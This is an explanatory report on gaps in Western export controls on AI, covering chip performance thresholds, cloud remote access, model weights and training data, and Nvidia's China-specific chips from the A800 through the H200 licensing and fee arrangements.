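# Gaps in Western export controls on AI: chips, cloud access, model weights and training data

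## How export law treats chips, cloud services, software and knowledge

Export controls are laws that require people and companies to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the State Department controls exports of most weapons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses, including computer chips. The EAR took their present form in 1996, and for most of the time since, they dealt with things like machine tools, encryption software and aircraft parts. Chips for artificial intelligence became a main concern only in October 2022.

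Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of specialized chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed controls on advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and some chipmaking equipment (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). It reinforced these controls in October 2023, with the stated aim of restricting China's access to the chips and the machines that make them (*Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*). The official reasons are military. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the government's concerns about misuse of advanced models: better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU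 Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a wider effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power they need for frontier AI, both civilian and military. The wider description fits the rules better, since Chinese online shops and weapons laboratories both need a license for an advanced chip.

A Chinese company that cannot buy the chip it wants can buy a weaker one or rent a strong one in another country. It can also download the weights of a finished model (the numbers the model consists of), train its own model on the answers of an American one, or read the published research. Export law treats these routes to AI capability very differently, mostly because of a few definitions.

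### Exports, reexports and in-country transfers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines an export in its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR) as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States." A reexport is the shipment of an item under the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's end use or end user within a single foreign country. If an American firm ships a server from California to Singapore, that is an export. If the buyer sends it on to Malaysia, that is a reexport, and if the Malaysian owner sells it to someone else in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. BIS tells foreign traders in its *Guidance on reexports* (2015) that each step can require an American license, even when nobody involved in it is American.

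Information can be exported without any shipment. The EAR use the word "technology" for information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, if a Chinese engineer in a Texas office reads controlled chip designs or learns their details in conversation, that is an export to China. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs and a person cannot readily read.

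This scheme suits chips well because a chip is an object with a maker, a buyer and a location, and the law can require a license whenever the buyer or location changes.

Renting computing time involves none of this. A customer in Shanghai sends data to a data center in Malaysia, the chips there process it, and the results come back over the network. The chips stay where they are and keep the same owner. BIS considered such services long before anyone used them to train a large AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that the EAR does not cover providing computing capacity to customers who pay to have their data stored or processed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) maintained this view for online stores where customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) explained that the provider does not ship or transmit any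 commodity, software or technology to the user.

This reading mattered much more once computing power became the scarce input for AI. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that until November 2026 the export rules did not stop a data center from serving customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. BIS likewise did not count it as an export when foreigners remotely used software hosted on an American server, so long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

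Export law is closely tied to the transfer of things from one party to another, as its treatment of software keys shows. Under a provision of December 2024, a key that lets a customer use a piece of hardware carries the same license requirement as the hardware. Emailing a key for a server can therefore require the same license as exporting the server, although under the 2009 reading, selling a month of work on that server as a service required none.

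The BIS rule of November 2026 controls the chips used for remote access and leaves the definition of an export unchanged, although BIS could have closed the gap by counting remote access as an export. A supplier now needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. A change in end use also counts as an in-country transfer, so a data center that takes on such customers later can need a license for chips it already has.

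The same definitions limit this method. A chip that goes from a seller in Oregon to a data center in Virginia never leaves the United States, so it is not exported or reexported. Nor is this an in-country transfer, which must happen within a *foreign* country. BIS applies the new requirement to data centers "wherever located," but it can do so only when one of those three events occurs, and the rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers." A Chinese company may therefore still rent advanced chips in Virginia without triggering the new license requirement.

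### How a license requirement arises

An exporter first asks whether the item is subject to the EAR. Everything in the United States is, and so is everything of American origin anywhere in the world. Foreign goods are also subject to the EAR if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25 percent, or 10 percent if they are going to the countries under the strictest embargoes. Some foreign goods are covered because of the technology used to make them, whatever parts they contain. Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on five further questions, which exporters usually take in order.

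The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) start with what the item is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. In the same position as the A, the letter D marks software and E marks technology. An item that is subject to the EAR but is not on the list gets the label EAR99, and can go to most buyers in most countries without a license.

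After finding an item's ECCN, an exporter checks whether its destination requires a license. AI chips need a license for export to countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, along with Hong Kong, and the chip rules add Macau. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also covers Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS defines on national security and missile technology grounds and which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

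Whether an export needs a license depends on the end user as well as the destination. BIS maintains an Entity List of foreign organizations that may not receive specified items without a license. For many of them, the restriction covers everything subject to the EAR, even EAR99 goods. For AI chips, BIS also considers where the buyer's parent company is headquartered, so a Tokyo subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shenzhen needs a license for a chip that a Japanese company can buy without one.

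An export can also require a license because of its end use, even when the item, the country and the buyer would not. Two such uses are work on a supercomputer in China and now also supplying a data center that serves Chinese customers on a large scale.

End-use controls generally apply only to an exporter who has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The EAR define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability, which investigators may infer from a seller's willful avoidance of the facts, so sellers can't protect themselves by not asking. A seller may still escape liability if the buyer thoroughly deceived them. Under a destination-based control, however, sending a chip to Beijing without a license is a violation whether or not the shipper understood the rules. Destination controls are therefore easier to enforce than end-use controls, but they also burden many more honest buyers.

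If an export requires a license, the exporter may qualify for a license exception. Otherwise the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a policy for that type of case. These policies range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial.

### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips belong in 3A090, BIS needs a measure of speed that works across different designs. It uses total processing performance (TPP):

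TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. A chip gets through short numbers faster than long ones, so a bare count of operations would flatter a chip that works with short ones. Multiplying by the length corrects for this. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second at its peak, which gives

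1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

With 16-bit numbers, the H100 performs half as many operations, about 989.5 trillion per second, but its score is the same. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. Scores also add up across chips, so BIS can set limits for whole data centers. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s.

The second measure relates speed to size:

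Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimeters

The silicon of an H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4. For chips that combine several pieces of silicon, the area includes only pieces made with three-dimensional transistors. If the law limited only TPP, a designer could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each under the limit, and a buyer could wire them together again. A limit on performance density would catch these small chips because their density would still be high.

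Both figures describe theoretical peak arithmetic performance. They leave out how fast a chip reads its memory and exchanges data with neighboring chips, which matters a good deal in practice, especially for running a trained model. With any such formula, designers also know exactly where the limit is, and Nvidia has built chips to fall just under it.

### Chips that never touch American soil

The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to goods made abroad with American technology. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. The rule covers a chip shipped straight from Taiwan to China, even though the chip never enters the United States and may contain few or no American parts. The rule has several versions for different goods, countries and buyers.

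The version for AI chips has two tests. The first concerns how the item was made. An item meets it if it is the direct product of certain American-controlled technology or software, such as a chip design or chip-design software. An item also meets it if it comes from a plant where at least one essential machine is itself the direct product of American technology. BIS counts testing equipment as essential here. Every leading chip plant uses some American machinery, so nearly every advanced chip meets this test. To meet the second test, the item must be a chip in 3A090, a computer in 4A090, or one of a few related items.

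The rule for AI chips applies to shipments anywhere in the world, a scope that BIS kept when it removed other worldwide provisions in November 2026. It also covers Chinese-designed chips. When a company headquartered in China sends its own chip layout to a foreign plant for production, the layout can fall under the EAR if American software helped produce it and it describes a chip advanced enough for 3A090.

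The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for AI chips and some model weights worldwide. It treated a data center full of controlled chips as a kind of factory and the weights of a model trained there as its product, so a model that a foreign company trained abroad could fall under American export controls. The government never enforced the rule.

### What anyone may read

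The EAR does not apply to published information. Under section 734.7, *Published*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Examples include release through subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm submitted to a journal or conference, if the sender intends it to become public on acceptance.

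A companion section excludes the results of fundamental research. BIS defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. Material taught in a university's regular courses and anything that appears in a patent are also excluded. A company that keeps a result to itself loses the exclusion for that result.

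Whether sharing information requires an export license depends far more on whether its owner publishes it than on how important it is. A laboratory that posts a valuable training method on the internet needs no license, even though engineers in China can read it. If the laboratory keeps the method secret and explains it to one Chinese colleague, it may need one. Some encryption software remains subject to the EAR after publication, as do computer files ready for making a gun on a 3D printer or similar machine. BIS can therefore withhold the exclusion for published information from a narrow class of files it considers dangerous enough, but it has not done so for AI.

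Model weights count as published when a company puts them on a public website for anyone to download and pass on. The AI Diffusion Rule gave unpublished weights their own ECCN, 4E091, which the November 2026 rule removed. Unless another entry describes them, unpublished weights now fall into EAR99, where few restrictions apply beyond embargoes, the Entity List and the bans on certain end uses.

A company that runs a model on its own servers and sends its answers to a customer abroad is hosting software for remote use, which BIS has not regarded as an export. An answer could be an export if it contained controlled technology, such as the details of a weapon component, but the EAR does not restrict ordinary answers as such. Most training data is also outside the EAR, because novels, photographs and medical records are not information for developing or producing an item and so are not "technology."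 A separate Justice Department regulation, in force since April 2025, restricts bulk transfers of Americans' personal data to China and a few other countries.

### The rule of November 2026

The newest rule in this system took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, meaning that it is already binding although the public can comment until January 19, 2027. According to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, and the Treasury Department wrote the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the term that federal documents now use for artificial intelligence, under Executive Order 14434.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations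 who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule has four parts. First, it requires a license for chips in data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another D:5 country, with an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Second, it adds a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to forbidden buyers; companies with American headquarters are exempt if suppliers file reports. Third, it tightens the checks on foundries, the plants that make chips to other companies' designs. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI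 chip unless they can show otherwise, and some designers now have fewer ways to show it. Fourth, it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

Early in December 2026 the position was as follows.

| Route to AI capability | Controlled? | By which rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Controlled | ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, with the foreign direct product rule for chips made abroad |
| Rented computing abroad | Partly controlled | The November 2026 rule, above 12 million TPP per data center or group of linked data centers; recommendation systems exempt |
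| Rented computing in the United States | Not controlled by the chip rules | No export, reexport or in-country transfer takes place; the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 treat the service as outside the EAR |
| Model weights | Published: not controlled. Unpublished: only by general limits on destinations, users and uses | Section 734.7 excludes published weights; the November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091 |
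| Model outputs | Not controlled, unless an answer contains controlled technology | BIS does not regard remote use of hosted software as an export |
| Research and data | Published and fundamental research: not controlled. Bulk personal data: partly controlled | Sections 734.7 and 734.8 of the EAR; the Justice Department's data rule |

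## Chips designed to fall under the limits: the A800, H800 and H20

Nvidia has twice responded to BIS's numerical limits by openly and legally making chips for China that stayed just below them. In 2022 and 2023 it sold the A800 and the H800, which could train models almost as well as the chips BIS had just restricted. After BIS changed its formula in October 2023, Nvidia brought out the H20, which did arithmetic far more slowly than the restricted chips but read its memory faster, and the formula did not take memory into account.

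### The limits of October 2022

The first version of 3A090, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a license only for chips that reached both of two limits. A chip's speed multiplied by the bit length, a measure BIS renamed TPP a year later, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all its inputs and outputs except connections to working memory.

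Combining a speed limit with a bandwidth limit made some sense. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that exchange intermediate results many times a second, and a chip with slow connections spends part of its time waiting. With the bandwidth limit, the export-control entry covered chips suited to such clusters and left out fast chips mostly used alone, such as those in gaming computers.

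The A100, Nvidia's leading data-center chip before the H100, reached both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its link to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. For the A800, Nvidia kept the same arithmetic speed but slowed the link to 400 gigabytes per second, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune that compared the two chips using a Chinese distributor's specifications. One Chinese server maker was selling the A800 in a product it had earlier advertised with the A100. Nvidia told Reuters that the new chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. The entry also covered any chip that was "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so a software setting that the buyer could undo would not have exempted the chip.

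Nvidia modified the H100 the same way in 2023 and called the result the H800. Published figures for its link speed differ. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* puts it at around 300 gigabytes per second, about half the original rate, while Tom's Hardware gives 450. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that ran thousands of H800s, gave it as 400, down from 900. Nvidia sold the H100 in two versions, with links of 900 and 600 gigabytes per second, which may explain why "about half" was reported as both 450 and 300. All of these speeds are under the legal limit. Even a 450 link, added to the 128 gigabytes per second of the H100's ordinary connection to its server, brings the total to only 578.

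The slower link reduced the chips' overall performance by much less than the drop in link speed. It lengthens only the time that chips spend exchanging data, and programmers can arrange for much of the exchange to happen while the chips are computing. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) similarly explained that it had learned of chips that the 2022 limits did not cover with "nearly comparable AI model training capability." By then Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses data from the research firm SemiAnalysis to put the number of A800s and H800s in China at 790,000.

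### The limits of October 2023

The 2023 rule dropped the bandwidth limit, so slowing the link no longer helped. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under 3A090. The A800 scored 4,992 and the H800 scored 15,832, the same as the H100, so both now needed a license for China, which BIS would presumptively deny. (In one reply to a commenter in the same document, BIS states that it kept the bandwidth test. The text of 3A090 contains no such test.)

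For chips with a TPP below 4,800, BIS added limits that combine TPP with performance density. It also split entry 3A090 into two grades. Chips in the higher grade, 3A090.a, generally needed a license. Sellers could ship the weaker data-center chips in 3A090.b to China under a license exception if they first notified BIS, which then had 25 days to object.

Companies had complained that the 2022 text did not define an "operation," and BIS responded with a more exact formula. It uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so anyone with a data sheet can now work out a chip's score. The formula leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

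The specifications in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* give the H20 a speed of 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 148 trillion 16-bit operations. Both lead to the same score:

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368.

The H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100. If it uses the same piece of silicon, with an area of 814 square millimeters, its performance density is

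2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9.

BIS counts the whole area of the silicon, including circuits that don't work. Disabling part of a large chip therefore lowers both its TPP and its performance density. The H20 compares with the 2023 limits as follows.

| Limits in 3A090 | Grade | Does the H20 reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | a | No: its TPP is 2,368 |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | a | No: its density is about 2.9 |
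| TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, and density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | b | No: its TPP is 32 points too low |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | b | No: its density is about 2.9 |

The TPP limit of 2,400, rather than the density limit of 3.2, constrained the H20's design. A chip of 814 square millimeters reaches a density of 3.2 only at a TPP of about 2,605, which is already over 2,400. Nvidia kept the H20's TPP 1.3 percent below the limit. If it had gone slightly over, it would have had to notify BIS before shipping to China, and BIS could have objected. Below the limit, Nvidia could sell the H20 there without seeking permission or notifying anyone, unless it knew of a forbidden user or use.

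### Why buyers wanted a slower chip

The H20 performs arithmetic at less than a sixth of the H100's speed, but matches or beats the H100 in every other respect that matters to a data center. The H100 figures below come from the Nvidia data sheet in Cisco's *NVIDIA H100 80 GPU*, with the speed halved because Nvidia's advertised figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
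|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Link to other chips, gigabytes per second | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |

Because BIS no longer limited the link, Nvidia could restore it to full speed. The more important difference is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory.

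A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, an H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read them all once, and an H100 takes 20.9. The arithmetic takes the H20 half a millisecond and the H100 less than a tenth of one. Because both chips spend nearly all their time reading, the H20 is faster, writing at most about 57 tokens per second, compared with 48 for the H100.

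This rough calculation gives the H20 a 19 percent lead. *Ban the H20*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports a 20 percent lead in peak tokens per second, and a 25 percent shorter delay between tokens when the chip serves few users.

Which chip is faster depends heavily on how many users it serves at once. When a chip answers many people together, it can read the weights once and use them to write a token for each person. Reading the weights takes no longer with more users, but the arithmetic grows with each one. In the example above, arithmetic becomes the H20's bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous answers and the H100's at about 295. A busy service with short conversations would therefore do better with H100s. Long conversations favor the H20 again, because the chip must also store and reread data about everything written so far. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute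 for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted the chip banned, describes the H20 as 20 percent faster than the H100 for inference (running a trained model) without noting that the comparison depends on the number of users and the length of their conversations.

Its larger point is better supported. When BIS wrote the first limits in 2022, most of a model's ability came from training on huge amounts of text, which takes a lot of arithmetic. By early 2025, a growing share came from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and is trained on the successful ones, and from having the finished model reason at length before it answers. Both methods depend on generating large numbers of tokens, so the H20 became more useful for building leading models even though its specifications hadn't changed.

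### What Chinese developers trained on them

The best-known model trained on H800s is DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training the model on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days of continuous work. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.576 million. The figure covers the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 alarmed many American policymakers because it performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time.

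Both sides of the debate over export controls have used V3 as evidence. It showed that a chip made to satisfy the 2022 rule was good enough to train a model near the frontier. But the Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company had never lacked money and that its problem was the bans on advanced chips. DeepSeek's engineers had also put much effort into reducing the traffic between chips, which was more urgent because the link between them was slower.

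Developers also trained models on the H20, although Nvidia had made it mainly for inference. Tencent stated on the project page for Hunyuan-Large, a large language model it released in November 2024, that it had trained the model on H20s. This mattered legally because the end-use control on supercomputers in China also covers many chips outside 3A090, including the H20. The EAR define a supercomputer partly by its speed, and the Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place would reach the limit. It estimated that Tencent would have needed at least four months to train Hunyuan-Large on a cluster below the limit, and inferred from this that Tencent had probably built one above it. Tencent did not disclose how many chips it had used or for how long.

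ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed new orders for about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. To keep every cluster under the supercomputer limit, they would have had to spread the chips over nearly 500 data centers. Few companies would do that willingly, because large models run more efficiently when the chips are close together.

### From a license requirement to a Chinese ban

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and materials that it could no longer use as planned.

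The letter therefore covered memory bandwidth, which the published formula left out. But such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and 3A090 still has no limit on memory bandwidth. The Institute for Progress had proposed two ways to change the entry. BIS could extend its existing control on separately sold high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips, to data-center chips with such memory built in. Or it could make memory bandwidth a third measure beside TPP and density, which would be easier to adjust later. With an adjustable limit, however, designers could again build chips that fall just below it. Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX 6000D, used slower and cheaper memory, and Reuters reported in August 2025 that its bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below a limit of 1,400 that the April restrictions had set.

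By then the government had changed its mind about the H20. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had assured it that they would grant licenses. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that its American competitor AMD would pay the same share on a similar chip, the MI308. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

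Lawyers quickly pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a license application. Former security officials objected that a payment to the Treasury does nothing to reduce the military risk that had justified the license requirement a few months earlier. The administration did not put the arrangement into a regulation that summer. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s, so the government's share would have been at most $7.5 million.

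Sales were low mainly because Chinese officials opposed them. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including possible "backdoors," which Nvidia denied existed. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, which Washington had approved only in limited quantities. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) describes what followed as a ban on imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives.

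Nvidia next proposed selling China the B30A, a reduced version of its newer Blackwell chips. It was far too fast to fall under the limits, so its sale depended on a political decision, and in November 2025 Trump declined to allow it. A month later he agreed to license the H200, an older chip that Nvidia had not slowed down for China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, which left Chinese companies with little reason to want an H20.

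Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on November 17, 2026 that the company no longer ships licensed Hopper data-center products, including the H20 and H200, to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these products there in the quarter that ended on October 25. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

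### The argument from dependence

Throughout these changes, Nvidia has argued that selling to China serves American interests. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country," as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. The argument is largely about software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and switching to another company's chips takes time and reduces performance. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, they have little reason to switch. If they can't, they will have to use Chinese chips and fix the faults in the software. In time, Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could sell the improved product around the world. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said more bluntly in July 2025 that the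 United States should sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology.

Companies had raised related concerns with BIS years earlier. Some said that American manufacturers spend much of their Chinese revenue on research, and one warned that the 2022 controls had already boosted Chinese suppliers of materials. BIS accepted that Chinese companies might replace American suppliers, but replied that it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and could not get from Chinese manufacturers.

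Opponents of the sales answer that China does not have enough chips to meet demand. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, an Nvidia sale takes no business away from it and only adds to the computing power that Chinese developers have. The Institute for Progress makes this argument, and adds that Beijing can guarantee demand for Chinese chips through purchasing rules whatever Washington decides. The Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* traces the shortage to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor in one unit. It also points out that Nvidia sales in China could free Huawei's scarce chips for export, helping Huawei abroad, which Nvidia says the sales prevent. American buyers may also lose out, because Nvidia could not meet demand in 2025 and each H20 used factory capacity that could have produced a better chip for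 them.

Much therefore depends on whether Huawei is limited more by a lack of production capacity or a lack of customers. In 2025 the limit was clearly production, so Nvidia's critics had the stronger argument on that point. Their case will weaken as Chinese production grows, because losing a customer will then matter more to Huawei. Nvidia's argument about software is stronger. The Institute for Progress itself reports that Huawei's software often malfunctions and is hard to fix, and that Chinese companies train their models overwhelmingly on American chips. Developers who have no alternative to Huawei have a strong reason to help improve its software. But the benefit of selling them Nvidia chips instead is years away and hard to measure, while buyers can use the computing power as soon as the chips arrive.

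A policy of dependence also works only if China keeps buying the chips. By turning away the H20, Chinese officials showed that they take the danger of relying on Nvidia seriously, which supports the company's premise, and that they can limit that reliance when they choose. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies already had about a million H20s before the first license requirement.

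## Chips sold under license: the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under BIS's limits, but the H200 far exceeds them. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has faster memory. Its TPP is 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 at which a chip needs a license for China. Through most of 2025, BIS reviewed applications for such licenses with a presumption of denial. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the government would let Nvidia sell the H200, and AMD sell its competing MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. BIS changed how it treats license applications but left the limits in 3A090 in place.

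The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the decision into the EAR on January 15, 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, argued in a press release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." This is the argument from dependence again, applied to a much stronger chip.

### How the H200 compares

The makers' own specifications give these figures.

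| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,800 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,920 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8.0 |

The H200 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20 but reads its memory only 20 percent faster. Buyers therefore gain most in training and in answering many users at once, both of which the H20 did badly. With model weights stored in one byte each, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 206 simultaneous answers on the H200, compared with 37 on the H20.

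Huawei's best chips are the 910C, which does more arithmetic, and the newer 950DT, which reads its memory faster. The H200 beats both chips on both measures, although it leads the 910C in arithmetic by only 24 percent. Nvidia's advantage in software probably matters more to a developer than that lead. The B200, from the Blackwell generation that Washington still bars Nvidia from selling to China, has more than twice the H200's total processing performance (TPP).

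### What an applicant has to show

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for a chip if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. It evidently set the TPP ceiling to fit the MI325X, whose TPP is within half a percent of 21,000. A chip with almost a third more computing power than the H200 can therefore qualify.

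The bandwidth ceiling covers every kind of working memory, whether or not it is in the same package as the processor. BIS had published a limit on memory bandwidth, which its formula for the H20 left out. But the ceiling only determines how BIS reviews an application, and 3A090 itself still has no bandwidth limit.

BIS reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. It still presumes denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, can therefore apply for H200s to use in Beijing and have its application considered on the merits, but BIS would presume denial if the same chips were for a ByteDance data center in Malaysia.

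The volume limit compares exports with American sales of the same chip:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there.

Every H200 has the same TPP, so for a single model the cap works as a limit on the number of chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The American total runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application, which favors a chip that has been on the market for years. The cap also excludes chips made only for China, because they have no American sales. According to BIS's summary of the rule, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

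The exporter must also certify that its Chinese sales will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. This requirement addresses one of the complaints about the H20. The promise is hard to keep literally when demand exceeds supply, because TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related production lines. BIS has committed to checking applicants' statements routinely, by whatever methods it chooses.

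Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the deal. It may test a sample it picks from a batch, and it confirms that TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the links to other chips are no higher than the exporter stated. These tests would expose a mislabeled chip, but they don't show who will use it.

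BIS relies on the buyer to check who uses the chips. The applicant must describe how the buyer screens its customers and secures its building, and must confirm that no military user or company on the Entity List will get access, including over a network. The applicant must also name any remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out computing may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model trained on H200s, because anyone could then download them. But BIS would have trouble proving which chips a company in China had used for a given model.

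An applicant who does not provide these certifications, or promise them before export, faces the old presumption of denial.

### How the government collects 25 percent

According to ArcaMax, Trump wrote on social media that 25 percent "will be paid to the United States of America." The January rule does not mention the payment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points to a parallel increase in tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds. A Reuters report on the arrangement, carried by AsiaOne, describes a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States before going on to China.

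TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and, without the rule, could ship it directly to China. Because the rule favors only exports from the United States and requires testing there, Nvidia has to bring the chips into the country first, and the government collects the tariff when they arrive.

This arrangement avoids the most obvious legal problems of the 15 percent share on the H20, because a tariff applies to imports, not to exports or license applications. The government imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. That is an awkward basis for this tariff, because the chips enter the country only briefly so that a laboratory can test a few of them.

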